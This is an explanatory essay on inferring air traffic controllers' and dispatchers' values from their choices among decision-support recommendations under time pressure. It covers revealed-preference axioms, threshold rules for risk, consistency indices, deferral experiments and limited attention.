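# Inferring operators' values from their choices among recommended actions under time pressure

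## What a choice from a list of recommended actions records

Revealed preference is the inference that a person who chose one option while another was available ranks the chosen option higher. Economists devised it because they could observe shoppers' purchases but not their reasons. Researchers can try the same inference on operators, people who choose actions as part of their job, such as air traffic controllers, clinicians, dispatchers and medics. Unlike most shoppers, an operator has only seconds or minutes to choose from a short list of actions drawn up by a decision-support system, which marks one of them as its advice. The question is what can be inferred from that choice about the operator's values, such as how much delay a controller will accept to avoid a given risk.

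*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for AI support in power grids, railways and air traffic management, where operators trade off conflicting objectives under tight time limits. One of the design's eight functions is to learn from the operator's actions, and in one mode of working the operator can accept, reject or modify each piece of advice. Anyone who trains a system on those responses has to decide what an acceptance means, since operators may accept advice because they agree with it or because they are busy.

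Some tools don't mark a favourite. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room, gives operators different plans for relieving overloaded lines, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. It works from a forecast of up to 24 hours, so operators are under less time pressure. Their values are harder to infer from their choices when a tool marks a favourite and the deadline is short.

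### One conflict between two aircraft

Take an invented example. Two aircraft cruise at the same altitude on crossing tracks, and in six minutes they will pass closer together than the rules allow. Controllers call this a conflict. The display lists three ways to resolve it:

- Turn the northbound aircraft so that it passes behind the other. This costs the flight two minutes, and the system marks it as recommended.
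- Climb the northbound aircraft over the other. This costs no time if the aircraft gains height quickly. If it is heavy and climbs slowly, the controller will have to order a late avoiding turn.
- Turn the eastbound aircraft instead, which costs that flight three minutes.

The controller has twenty seconds to choose and picks the climb after eleven. The data on this case form a choice record with five fields.

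| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Menu (the actions open to the operator, as displayed) | Turn northbound; climb northbound; turn eastbound |
| Recommended action | Turn northbound |
| Time limit | 20 seconds |
| Action chosen | Climb northbound |
| Response time (from display to choice) | 11 seconds |

Classical choice theory uses only the menu and the action chosen. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, see no reason to ignore other information that an observer has. Their main example is the order of a list. Someone who takes the first satisfactory item may choose differently from two lists that hold the same items in different orders, and an observer who records both lists as the same set loses the information that explains the difference. The menu field should therefore preserve the order in which the actions appear on the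 screen. The same reasoning justifies logging the recommended action, the time limit and the response time, which are as observable as the choice and bear on how it was made.

The record does not include how likely the controller thought a slow climb was, or which of the three lines the controller read. Where operators may modify the advice, some will choose an action that was not on the list, such as a smaller turn, and the analyst must then decide whether to add that action to the list or leave the case out.

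### From choices to a ranking, and from the ranking to values

To say what the choice of the climb reveals, we need to distinguish four terms that are close to synonyms in ordinary speech. A *preference* is a ranking of options by how far each serves the chooser's objectives, whatever these are. *Utility* is a set of numbers that represents such a ranking, with a higher number for a higher-ranked option. When no risk is involved, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preference as 100, 7 and 0. *Values* are the weights an operator gives to outcomes, such as delay against risk, when choosing in the role. *Welfare* is how well a person's own life goes.

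A ranking covers only the options in one case, and it can change in the next case even when the controller's values stay the same. For example, a controller may rank the climb above the turn for a lightly loaded aircraft and below it for a heavy one, with the same weights on delay and risk both times. The ranking is even less informative about the controller's own welfare, because the two-minute delay affects the passengers and the airline, while the controller's life is much the same whichever flight arrives late.

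The inference has two steps. The first is to find a ranking that fits a series of choices, which is possible only if the choices pass certain consistency tests. The second is to infer from that ranking what the operator considers important, or what makes the operator better off. Much of the dispute over revealed preference concerns the second step, for reasons that go back to the method's origin.

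In a 1938 article in *Economica*, Paul Samuelson made the original proposal to infer preferences from purchases. He argued that utility, once discredited as a psychological concept, could offer only circular explanations. An economist could say that a buyer took the good with the higher utility, but the only evidence of the higher utility was that the buyer took it. Theorists had by then retreated to indifference, the rates at which a buyer would swap one good for another and be no worse off. Samuelson objected that if nobody knows utility by introspection, many people will say the same of those rates. Under his alternative, a buyer who takes one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first, and the theory requires only that the buyer's other purchases do not contradict it.

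Economists hoped that revealed preference would give them, in part, a compact description of behaviour. In his Nobel lecture (Nobel Prize, 2018), Samuelson observed that physicists find it useful to say that Galileo's ball rolls down a slope *as if* to minimise a certain integral. He placed his early papers on revealed preference in the same line of work, which relates a description of behaviour to the solution of a maximising problem. According to Econlib's short biography, *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he also wanted to be able to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off.

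Predicting a controller's choices is very different from inferring what the controller values. A physicist can predict where a ball will go without assuming that it has objectives. Similarly, a ranking that fits a controller's past choices may be all an engineer needs to predict the next one, but that does not show that the controller cares about delay as much as the ranking implies.

Rubinstein and Salant distinguish *behavioural preferences*, the ranking that a person's choices are consistent with maximising, from *mental preferences*, the person's actual attitudes to the options. The standard approach in economics assumes that the two are identical. To show that this is a substantive assumption, Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who has a clear sense of what is desirable but, through some fault or irrelevant rule of thumb, always picks the worst option by that measure. An observer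 could recover a complete ranking from this person's choices, because they are perfectly consistent, but it would be the reverse of the person's mental preferences. They acknowledge that the example is extreme, but it shows that consistent choices don't guarantee that the two kinds of preferences match.

In 1977 the philosopher and economist Amartya Sen complained that economics expects a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done, and describe their actual choices (the passage is reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). These four may roughly coincide for a shopper buying lunch, but they can easily differ for a controller. Avoiding an awkward conversation with a supervisor might be in the controller's interest, while the controller's idea of what should be done may come from a manual.

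Whether choices are evidence of welfare depends on what welfare is, which philosophers dispute. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) distinguishes theories that tie welfare to mental states such as happiness or pleasure, to the satisfaction of the person's own preferences, or to goods such as health, education and friendship, whatever the person feels or prefers. Choices are direct evidence of welfare only on the preference-satisfaction view, and only if they reveal preferences, which the paper notes that philosophers and welfare economists frequently assume. That assumption would not help much with operators, because a controller on shift is choosing on behalf of other people. It is therefore sensible to infer the values operators hold in their role and mostly leave welfare aside.

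### The threshold rule for choice under risk

The climb was a gamble, so how much risk the controller found acceptable reflects their values. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a simple model of such choices. The operator picks a safe or a risky action, and the outcome then turns out good or bad. The risky action is better if the outcome is good, and the safe action is better otherwise. The paper's running example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. Releasing is the risky action, and the bad outcome is that the defendant commits a crime or fails to appear.

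There are two possible mistakes. The operator can hold back needlessly, at a cost of c_I, or act when it goes badly, at a cost of c_II. For the controller, with the choice narrowed to turning or climbing the northbound aircraft, the costs look like this:

| | Turn (safe) | Climb (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft would climb quickly (good) | c_I | 0 |
| Aircraft would climb slowly (bad) | 0 | c_II |

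The zeros appear because each entry counts only the loss beyond that of the best action in hindsight. Suppose that an early turn loses 1 unit and a failed climb, including its late avoiding turn, loses 4. If the aircraft would have climbed quickly, climbing would have lost nothing and the early turn wasted 1 unit, so c_I is 1. If it would have climbed slowly, the early turn was the best action and the failed climb lost 3 units more, so c_II is 3.

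Let p be the probability of the bad outcome. The expected cost of climbing is p × c_II, and the expected cost of turning is (1 − p) × c_I. An operator who wants the lower expected cost takes the risky action as long as p × c_II is no greater than (1 − p) × c_I. Rearranging gives the rule:

Take the risky action if p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II).

With losses of 1 and 3, the threshold is 0.25. At a probability of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.6 for the climb and 0.8 for the turn, so the controller should choose the climb. At 0.3, it is 0.9 for the climb and 0.7 for the turn, so the controller should choose the turn.

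McLaughlin and Spiess derive the threshold from the costs. An observer of operators wants to go the other way, and the algebra allows it. If p* is the threshold, then

c_II / c_I = (1 − p*) / p*.

A controller who switches from climbing to turning at 0.25 therefore treats a failed climb as 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as bad as a needless turn. That ratio is a value in the sense defined above, a weight on one outcome relative to another. The observer can infer only this ratio, not how much the controller minds either mistake in absolute terms, because weights of 10 and 30 produce the same threshold as weights of 1 and 3.

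Nobody observes a threshold directly, and a single choice only puts a limit on it. If the controller climbs when p is 0.2, the threshold is at least 0.2, and the ratio is at most 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the same controller turns when p is 0.3, the threshold is below 0.3, and the ratio is above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Together, the two choices put the ratio between about 2.3 and 4. More cases with p between 0.2 and 0.3 would narrow that range, provided that the controller applies the same weights each time.

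### What the inference assumes

All of this arithmetic rests on assumptions about how the controller arrived at the climb.

A choice shows what the controller preferred among all the listed options only if the controller considered every one. Rubinstein and Salant state that in the standard approach, the chooser correctly identifies all the available objects. If turning the eastbound aircraft is on the third line of the display and the controller never read that far, the choice reveals nothing about the controller's view of that option, but the record looks the same as if the controller had considered and rejected it.

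The choice must also follow from the kind of evaluation that the observer assumes. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel that another available hotel beats on both stars and price, and then chooses among the rest by a more complicated rule. Suppose hotel B beats hotel C on both. Offered A, B and C, the traveller drops C and takes A. Offered only A and C, the traveller has no reason to drop C and may take it. If the traveller does, an observer who assumes a single ranking will conclude both that A ranks above C and that C ranks above A. Knowing the procedure would let the observer work out both of its stages from the choices. A choice can therefore be informative without meaning that the chosen option ranks highest, but the observer has to start from the right model of the chooser.

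Inferring values from a choice requires that the presentation of the options not affect the choice. A *frame* is a feature of the presentation that can change the choice but not how good the options are for the chooser. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, a person receives the files of two candidates, A and B, stacked in alphabetical order, and picks A. An observer infers that the person prefers A, but the person ignored the contents and took the top file. An action's position on a controller's screen could affect the choice in the same way. The recommendation mark is harder to classify, because it draws the eye but may also carry information about which action is better.

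The observer must also know what the operator believed. The p in the threshold rule is the operator's own probability, based on everything the operator knows, which may include things the system does not. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the human and the algorithm each have a private signal. The judge, for instance, hears the defendant answer questions in court. Similarly, a controller may have heard the pilot mention a full load of fuel. An observer who uses the system's probability instead of the controller's will mistake a difference in belief for a difference in values.

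Critics of revealed preference have long said that this dependence on beliefs defeats the purpose of a method meant to do without mental states. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) replies that beliefs can enter into how the options are described, and that preferences over the options so described can still be patterns of choice. On this view, a controller who turned the aircraft because of a mistaken belief that there was traffic above rejected "climb into traffic", not the climb on the display. This may well rescue the theory from incoherence, but it is less help to an analyst whose log records only the words on the display, and who must still find out what the controller took them to mean.

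## Testing choices for consistency and recovering a ranking

Economists have three standard tests of whether a series of choices is consistent, the weak, strong and generalized axioms of revealed preference. All three need the same options to appear on more than one menu. So suppose that a simulator replays the conflict between the two aircraft several times with different lists of actions, and that the controller's beliefs about the aircraft do not change.

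### The three axioms

The *weak axiom* rules out direct reversals. A controller who picks A from a list that includes B must never pick B from a list that includes A. A controller violates the axiom by picking "climb" from a list of "turn", "climb" and "slow down", and later picking "turn" from a list of just "turn" and "climb".

The *strong axiom* forbids cycles of any length. Suppose the controller sees the same three actions in pairs and picks the climb over the turn, the turn over slowing down, and slowing down over the climb. Each pair appears only once, so no choice directly reverses another and the weak axiom holds. But the choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the actions fits all three.

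When a log records one action per case, both axioms treat every choice as a strict preference. That may be unfair to a controller who thought two actions equally good and picked either. But simply allowing ties makes the test useless. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) point out in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that a chooser who is indifferent between all the options could make any choices at all, so every log would be consistent with some ranking that allows ties.

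The *generalized axiom* gets around this with outside knowledge that some options are strictly better than others. It permits cycles made up entirely of ties and forbids any cycle with a strict step in it. For an operator's menu, the outside knowledge could be that less delay and less risk are both good. Take three plans:

- Plan A has a delay of 6 and a risk of 1.
- Plan B has a delay of 3 and a risk of 2.
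- Plan C has a delay of 4 and a risk of 3, so it is worse than B on both counts.

Suppose B is strictly better than C. A controller picks A over B, and on another occasion picks C over A. These choices imply that A is at least as good as B and that C is at least as good as A. With the assumption about B and C, they form a cycle that indifference can't explain, even though the controller never chose between B and C.

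### What the theorems allow an observer to conclude

A test is useful only if passing it guarantees that a ranking exists, which depends on which menus the observer has seen. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that the weak axiom is enough when the observer sees choices from every finite menu. For example, if the observer also sees the controller choose from all three actions in the cycle above, the choice will be a direct reversal, because whichever action the controller picks has lost to another in a pair.

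Observing choices from every menu is hard because the number of menus grows quickly with the number of options. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets*, count 26 menus of two or more options when there are 5 options in all, 1,013 when there are 10, and 32,752 when there are 15. According to Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2002), in *Consistent Rationalizability*, Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that Arrow's results need only the menus of two and three options. With 10 options that is 165 menus, which is feasible in a simulator but not in a control room, where the traffic determines the controller's options.

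If the collection of menus is arbitrary, the observer needs the strong axiom. Hendrik Houthakker introduced it in 1950 for consumers' purchases, and Marcel Richter proved a general version in 1966 for menus of any kind. Nishimura and colleagues note that Richter's theorem assumes the observer sees every option the chooser would have been happy to take from each menu. An operator's log contains only one action per case, so an analyst who relies on the theorem assumes that the operator had no ties for first place.

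De Clippel and Rozen describe a simple way to check for cycles. The analyst finds an option that the operator never chose over any other, puts it at the bottom of the ranking and removes it, then repeats the process with the options that remain. When several options qualify, it doesn't matter which one the analyst removes. If the controller picked the climb over the turn and slowing down over the climb, the turn goes at the bottom, the climb next and slowing down at the top. If the controller also picked the turn over slowing down, the procedure can't start, because the controller chose each action over another.

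The procedure finds a ranking, but other rankings often fit the log too. If the controller picks the climb from a list of three, we don't learn whether they prefer the turn or slowing down, so either could rank second. To predict choices from a new menu, De Clippel and Rozen count an option as possible if adding that choice to the log would leave the log consistent. By this standard, the controller might pick either option from a menu of the turn and slowing down, so we can't predict that choice from the log.

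### Ambulances and budgets

Some operators divide a resource instead of picking from a list. A dispatch manager decides how many ambulances to keep available in each district, and a bed manager decides how to divide staff among wards. Both resemble a shopper dividing money among goods, so the theorems about budgets apply to their choices.

Suppose a manager has twelve crews. On Monday, because of roadworks in the north, keeping one ambulance available takes two crews there but only one in the south. On Tuesday the roadworks have moved south, and the numbers are reversed. The manager provides the following cover.

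| | Crews per ambulance, north | Crews per ambulance, south | Ambulances chosen (north, south) | Crews needed for the other day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 5, 2 | 9 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 2, 5 | 9 |

On Monday the manager could have provided Tuesday's cover with nine crews, leaving three, enough for another ambulance in either district. If more ambulances are better, Monday's choice must rank strictly above Tuesday's. But on Tuesday the manager could have provided Monday's cover and still had three crews left, so Tuesday's choice must also rank strictly above Monday's, which violates all three axioms.

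Suppose that an ambulance takes one crew in both districts on both days, and the manager chooses seven ambulances for the first district and five for the second on Monday, then five and seven on Tuesday. The manager could have made either choice on either day, so the strong axiom fails. The generalized axiom holds because neither choice would have left a crew to spare on the other day, and the manager may regard the two as equal.

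Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem covers this setting and requires only a finite number of observed budgets, with one choice from each. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a consumer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function could have produced the data if and only if the data contain no cycle with a strict relation. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test such data for consistency, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility.

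The extra power comes from the budget. Each allocation shows that the manager passed over every alternative the budget allowed, and the assumption that more is better makes some of those comparisons strict. A choice from a menu of three actions rules out at most two alternatives.

### Scoring near-misses

People make mistakes, and one mistake is enough to fail an exact test, so analysts also measure how far a set of choices is from consistency.

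The *Houtman-Maks index* is the smallest number of choices that the analyst must remove for the rest to fit a ranking. The remaining choices form the largest consistent subset. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three options. Someone picks x over y, z over x and z over y, but picks y when all three are available. If the analyst removes that last choice, the remaining choices fit the ranking z, x, y, so the index is 1.

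The index treats all mistakes alike. The newer Swaps index counts the better options the person passed over in each choice and adds them up, using the ranking that makes the total smallest. In the same example it is 2, because y ranks below both x and z. The Swaps index therefore distinguishes a controller picking the second-best action from one picking the worst, but neither index measures how much worse the chosen action was.

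Afriat's efficiency index uses the budget to measure the size of a mistake. The analyst shrinks every budget by the same proportion until no contradiction remains. In the ambulance example, the other day's choice needed nine crews out of twelve, so the contradiction disappears when the budgets shrink to 9/12, and the index is 0.75. Loosely, the manager's choices make sense if we allow for a quarter of the crews being wasted. The index is a single number for the whole set of choices, so it doesn't identify which days the manager went wrong. It also has no direct counterpart for a list of actions without prices.

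*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) used the Houtman-Maks index in an experiment that let people express ties. The 138 subjects saw 50 menus of two to four gift-card pairs and could mark as many pairs as they wanted on each. At the end, the computer picked one menu at random, and the subject received a pair from it. Subjects who had marked every pair on that menu got one at random, while those who had marked only some lost money if they switched to an unmarked pair. This gave people a reason to mark only the pairs they liked best.

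On average, Gerasimou had to remove about 11 of a subject's 50 choices to make the rest consistent, whereas even the most consistent of 10,000 simulated random choosers needed 25 removals. One hundred subjects needed 15 or fewer, and 83% of those had at least one tie in their best-fitting rankings. Ties seem to be common enough that an analyst shouldn't rule them out just because the log can record only one action. Letting operators mark several actions on the spot would take more time, however. With two pairs on the menu, subjects took 5.8 seconds on average when they marked one and 7.6 seconds when they marked both, though some of the difference may just be the extra click.

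### How easily a random chooser passes

A good consistency score means little if random choices would often earn it too. With three options shown in pairs, there are three choices and eight possible patterns. Two of these are cycles, so a random chooser passes 75% of the time. With four options, there are six pairs and 64 patterns, of which 24 correspond to a ranking, so the pass rate is 37.5%. With five options, it is still about 12%.

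Longer menus make the test much harder to pass by luck. In the experiments by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who had to choose from all 26 menus that can be formed from five products could produce about 310 billion different patterns. Only 120 of these fit a strict ranking, or roughly one in 2.6 billion (the paper gives one in 2.83 billion, which makes no practical difference).

Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for luck with a measure that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991. It subtracts the share of random choosers who would pass from the share of real people who pass. If 80% of controllers passed the test with three pairs, the measure would be only 0.05. The correction matters because operators' logs differ in length and in how often options recur, and a controller with a short log will tend to look more consistent than one with a long log.

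### When every case is new

In most operational logs, options rarely recur. A turn today involves a different delay, risk and amount of traffic than a turn yesterday. An analyst can still compare cases by describing each action by its outcomes and assuming a formula for how the operator weighs them.

Take the simplest one:

value = −delay − w × risk

Delay is in minutes and risk is in points on some scale. The weight w is the number of minutes that the operator would accept to reduce the risk by one point. Suppose a controller picks an action with a delay of 10 and a risk of 1 over one with a delay of 4 and a risk of 3. If the controller is maximising value, then

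−10 − w ≥ −4 − 3w

so 2w ≥ 6, and w is at least 3. The controller accepted six more minutes to avoid two points of risk, so each point must be worth at least three minutes. Two more choices give two more limits.

| Chosen (delay, risk) | Rejected (delay, risk) | Limit on w |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 1 | 4, 3 | At least 3 |
| 2, 4 | 12, 2 | At most 5 |
| 3, 5 (in a hurry) | 9, 2 | At most 2 |

The two unhurried choices put w between 3 and 5. The hurried choice puts it at 2 or below, so no single weight fits all three.

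Yet the controller's choices violate neither the weak nor the strong axiom. The six actions are all different, so the choices cannot contain a reversal or a cycle. The choices also satisfy the generalized axiom, because adding the comparisons in which one action is better on both delay and risk produces no cycle. An analyst who ran only these tests would report that the controller is perfectly consistent, although anyone would have passed the weak and strong axioms on these menus.

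The contradiction therefore comes from the formula, which may be wrong. Suppose the controller minds the first points of risk most, and treats risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as equivalent to 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10 minutes of delay. In minutes of delay, the chosen actions then total 10, 11 and 13, and the rejected ones 12, 18 and 15. All three choices, including the hurried one, are then correct. This explanation can work if risk is a score on a display, but it is much less plausible if risk is the probability of one particular bad outcome, because a controller who minimises expected loss should mind each percentage point equally.

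If we keep the formula, we have to decide which choice to distrust, and the consistency indices don't settle it. Removing the hurried choice leaves a weight between 3 and 5, while removing the choice of the 10-minute delay leaves a weight of at most 2. Either way we remove one choice, so the Houtman-Maks index is 1 and there are two largest consistent subsets, which imply very different weights. Minimising the total loss from mistakes gives a worse answer. The best-fitting weight is then exactly 2, at which the hurried choice is not a mistake and the careful choice of the 10-minute delay loses two minutes' worth of value. The reason to distrust the hurried choice is the time pressure on the controller, which the time limit and response time in the choice record would show.

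The formula does at least make a test possible. In the table's three pairs, the two actions would tie at weights of 3, 5 and 2. These ties divide the possible weights into four ranges, each with its own pattern of choices, so four of the eight possible patterns are consistent with some weight. A random chooser would pass half the time. With ten such pairs, each tying at a different weight, only 11 of 1,024 patterns would pass, or about 1%. So a log can provide a demanding test even if every case in it is new, but it tests the ranking and the formula together. If the choices fail the test, the analyst can't tell from the failure alone whether the ranking or the formula was at fault.

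### When the menu changes what an option means

Sen's best-known objection to the axioms also concerns whether the options are described correctly. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that a set of choices can't be called consistent or inconsistent without reference to what the person is trying to do. For example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would have taken that same apple if there had been another. According to the axioms, the guest prefers no apple to the apple and also prefers the apple to no apple, even though there is nothing odd about the guest's behavior.

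The guest's behaviour violates the Chernoff condition, which requires that an option picked from a menu still be picked when other options are removed. Property β adds that if two options are both picked from a menu, adding more options can't make one of them a pick and not the other. Sen himself had proved that choices fit a transitive ranking exactly when they satisfy both conditions. Suzumura (2007) uses this result in his work on collective choice in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*.

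The last-apple problem also arises with operators. Suppose a dispatcher can send ambulance 1, the only one at a nearby station, or ambulance 2, which is further away. The dispatcher sends ambulance 2 so that the nearby district keeps its cover, but would send ambulance 1 if the nearby station had another ambulance. A log that identifies ambulances only by number would show a reversal, although the dispatcher followed the same sensible policy in both cases.

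In another of Sen's examples, you accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but you would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered tea or cocaine, because you would have learned something about the host from the extra option. A controller can learn from the menu on a screen in the same way. If "emergency descent" appears as a third option, the controller may conclude that the situation is worse than it looked and pick the cautious turn over the climb. The controller now believes the climb is riskier, but still gives delay and risk the same weights.

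The usual reply is to describe the options more fully. "Send the last ambulance" and "send one of two ambulances" are different actions with different consequences, so a dispatcher who treats them differently has not reversed a preference. Thoma's defence of revealed preference similarly relies on including the chooser's beliefs in the description of the options. But if the description of each action includes the whole menu it came from, no action ever appears on two different menus, and the axioms become impossible to violate, as with the six different actions above.

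The description has to be limited, and for operators a reasonable limit can be based on their role. It should include whether a district keeps its ambulance cover, because that matters to patients, but not an action's position on the list, which doesn't. It's best for the analyst to decide what to include before looking at the choices, since almost any reversal can be explained away afterwards.

The analyst can also model the rule separately. In this model, the dispatcher first rules out any action that would leave a district without cover, much as Rubinstein and Salant's traveller first eliminates some hotels, and then picks the best of the rest. This is attractive when the rule is in a manual, because the analyst can look it up instead of guessing it from the choices.

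Sen seems right that a violation doesn't prove an operator is irrational. But it does prove that no single strict ranking of the options, as described in the log, explains all the choices. An analyst needs to know this before inferring values from such a ranking.

### Choices people would rather have put off

An operator may also choose inconsistently because they have no ranking to reveal, at least for some pairs of actions. Someone who can't decide between two actions but has to pick one may pick differently next time. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people choose more consistently when they are free not to choose.

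Subjects in two experiments at the University of St Andrews, the first in 2013–14 and the second in 2018, saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets were similar in price but different enough to be awkward to compare. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now".

At the end, the computer picked one menu at random for each subject, who then made a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset they chose. Winners paid a smaller fee if they had deferred on that menu (£1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second) and a larger fee (£4 or £6) if they changed an earlier choice.

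About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and that group deferred on nearly half of the menus. The pooled results below leave out the deferrals themselves.

| | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subjects | 128 | 154 |
| No violation of the weak or strong axiom | 57% | 71% |
| Average Houtman-Maks index | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Pass rate minus random pass rate (Selten's measure) | 0.570 | 0.609 |

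The gap of 14 percentage points is statistically significant in the pooled data (p = 0.018), though not in either experiment alone. Everyone who violated the strong axiom also violated the weak one. Arrow's theorem guarantees this for the people forced to choose, because they had chosen from every menu.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After the correction for luck, the gap shrinks from 14 points to about 4. The researchers also excluded 58 people in the free-to-defer group from the first experiment because they deferred when only one headset was on offer. They report that the main results hold, with stronger statistical significance, when these people are included.

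The clearest difference was among people who found decisions hard. The researchers gave everyone an indecisiveness questionnaire and compared the top and bottom thirds. Among the most decisive, 70% were consistent when forced to choose and 72% when free to defer. Among the most indecisive, the figures were 47% and 78%. These percentages aren't corrected for the number of choices, so they probably overstate the benefit of deferring, but that can't explain the 23-point gap between decisive and indecisive people who were forced to choose.

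For people who deferred, the researchers also tested whether a complete ranking or a ranking with gaps better explained their whole pattern of choices and deferrals. Under a ranking with gaps, a person chooses only if one option beats all the others on the menu, and otherwise defers. This explanation fitted better for 81% of them, and perfectly for 30%. A perfect fit doesn't prove that someone had such a ranking, as the researchers acknowledge, but it makes deferral look more like real indecision than confusion.

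Consistency also improved with practice. Among people forced to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, even though they learned nothing new about the headsets. Dropping everyone's first five choices narrowed the gap between the groups from 14 points to 8. An analyst might therefore give less weight to an operator's first cases with a new kind of decision.

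A controller with two aircraft on crossing tracks has to choose an action, so every controller is in the same position as the forced group, with haste as a further source of error. But someone could ask afterwards whether the controller had a clear favourite or just had to pick something. If the controller just had to pick, the choice is weak evidence of a ranking, and the analyst could record the two actions as unranked instead of counting the next reversal as a mistake.

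## Options the operator never considered

An operator's choice gives no information about actions the operator never read, yet the consistency tests count every unchosen action on the menu as rejected. The options a person looks at and weighs are called the *consideration set*.

Without some assumption about which options the operator considered, no choice in the log is reliable evidence of the operator's values. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention* that a person's choices fit any ranking if we can claim that the person ignored every option except the one they picked.

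### Inferring attention from changed choices

Masatlioglu and colleagues get around this with one assumption about how the consideration set changes with the menu. If S is the menu and Γ(S) is the part of it that the person considers, then:

If y is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without y) = Γ(S).

In other words, removing an option the person was ignoring does not change which options they consider. Someone who always reads the first two lines satisfies this condition, and so does someone who looks only at the cheapest and the safest option.

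Suppose a person picks x from S, but picks something else when y is removed. If they had been ignoring y, they would have considered the same options both times and picked x both times. So they must have considered y, and since they still picked x over it, they rank x above y.

This is the only way to learn directly that x ranks above y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that every other comparison the choices reveal comes from chaining such results, so that if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z.

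Suppose a controller reads only the first two lines, and their true ranking puts turning the eastbound aircraft first, climbing second, and turning the northbound aircraft third. We ignore the recommendation mark for now.

| Menu, in display order | Choice |
|---|---|
| Turn northbound, climb, turn eastbound | Climb |
| Climb, turn eastbound | Turn eastbound |
| Turn northbound, climb | Climb |
| Turn northbound, turn eastbound | Turn eastbound |

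An operational log might contain only the first row. Under the standard reading, that row means the controller prefers the climb to the eastbound turn, when in fact the controller prefers the turn. With all four rows, the standard reading yields contradictory preferences, because the first two rows violate the weak axiom.

Masatlioglu and colleagues' method lets us infer less. Removing the northbound turn from the full menu changes the choice, so the controller considered that turn and ranks the climb above it. Removing the eastbound turn doesn't change the choice, so we can't tell whether the controller considered it or whether it ranks first, second or last.

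Even a cautious version of the standard reading can go wrong. Bernheim and Rangel proposed counting y as better than x if people sometimes choose y when x is available and never choose x when y is available. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a shopper who visits only a supermarket's first aisle, which holds two products. Products x and y are too bulky to share an aisle, and y gets the first aisle whenever it is in stock. The shopper therefore never sees x when y is in stock, so the rule can rank y above x even if the shopper prefers x.

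With x, y, z and t all in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and the shopper takes z. When y sells out, x replaces it and the shopper takes x. When z sells out too, t replaces it and the shopper takes t. The first change in choice shows that the shopper prefers z to y, and the second shows that they prefer x to z, so they prefer x to y. But x is in the other aisle whenever y is in stock, so the shopper never takes x then, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore ranks y above x.

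The method infers a preference only when removing an unchosen action changes the operator's choice, a reversal that counts against the operator in the usual tests. If an operator's choices from every menu are perfectly consistent, this never happens, and the method reveals no ranking at all. The operator may have weighed every action or looked only at the one they chose.

The assumption about ignored options can also fail. A controller who reads two lines of a crowded screen might read three if one of the unread lines were removed. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention a rival model of this kind, in which shoppers notice a product more easily on an emptier shelf.

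### Stopping at a good-enough option

People may also stop reading because they have found something acceptable. In 1955 Herbert Simon described a person who examines options one at a time and stops at the first that meets some standard. This behavior is known as *satisficing*. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested the idea on students at New York University.

Each option was an amount of money written in words as a series of additions and subtractions, so working out its value took effort. The menus had 10, 20 or 40 options, each with three or seven operations. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time overall, from 7% with ten three-operation options to 65% with forty seven-operation options.

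In a second experiment, 76 students could change their selection as often as they liked and earned whatever they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so they had a reason to keep their current favourite selected. They almost always switched from a lower amount to a higher one, which suggests they were working out the sums one by one. Caplin and colleagues then estimated a stopping level for each type of menu. Students stopped above this level and carried on below it in about 86% of cases with short sums and 78% with long ones, compared with 50% for random stopping.

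In the standard theory of search, the best stopping level is where the expected gain from another option equals the cost of examining it. The amounts in the experiment followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4, so the expected gain at a stopping level of u dollars is about 4e^(−u/4). With ten short sums and no time limit, the estimated level was about $10, which implies a cost of 33 cents per option. With ten long sums, it was $8.40, which implies 49 cents. People therefore seem to settle for less when each option is harder to examine, and an operator in a hurry may do the same.

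Under the theory, the level also shouldn't depend on the length of the menu, but it did. With forty short sums, it was about $16.40, which implies a cost of only 7 cents per sum, although a short sum is no easier to work out on a longer menu. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people use a rule of thumb instead of calculating the best level. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that an operator applies the same standard to every menu.

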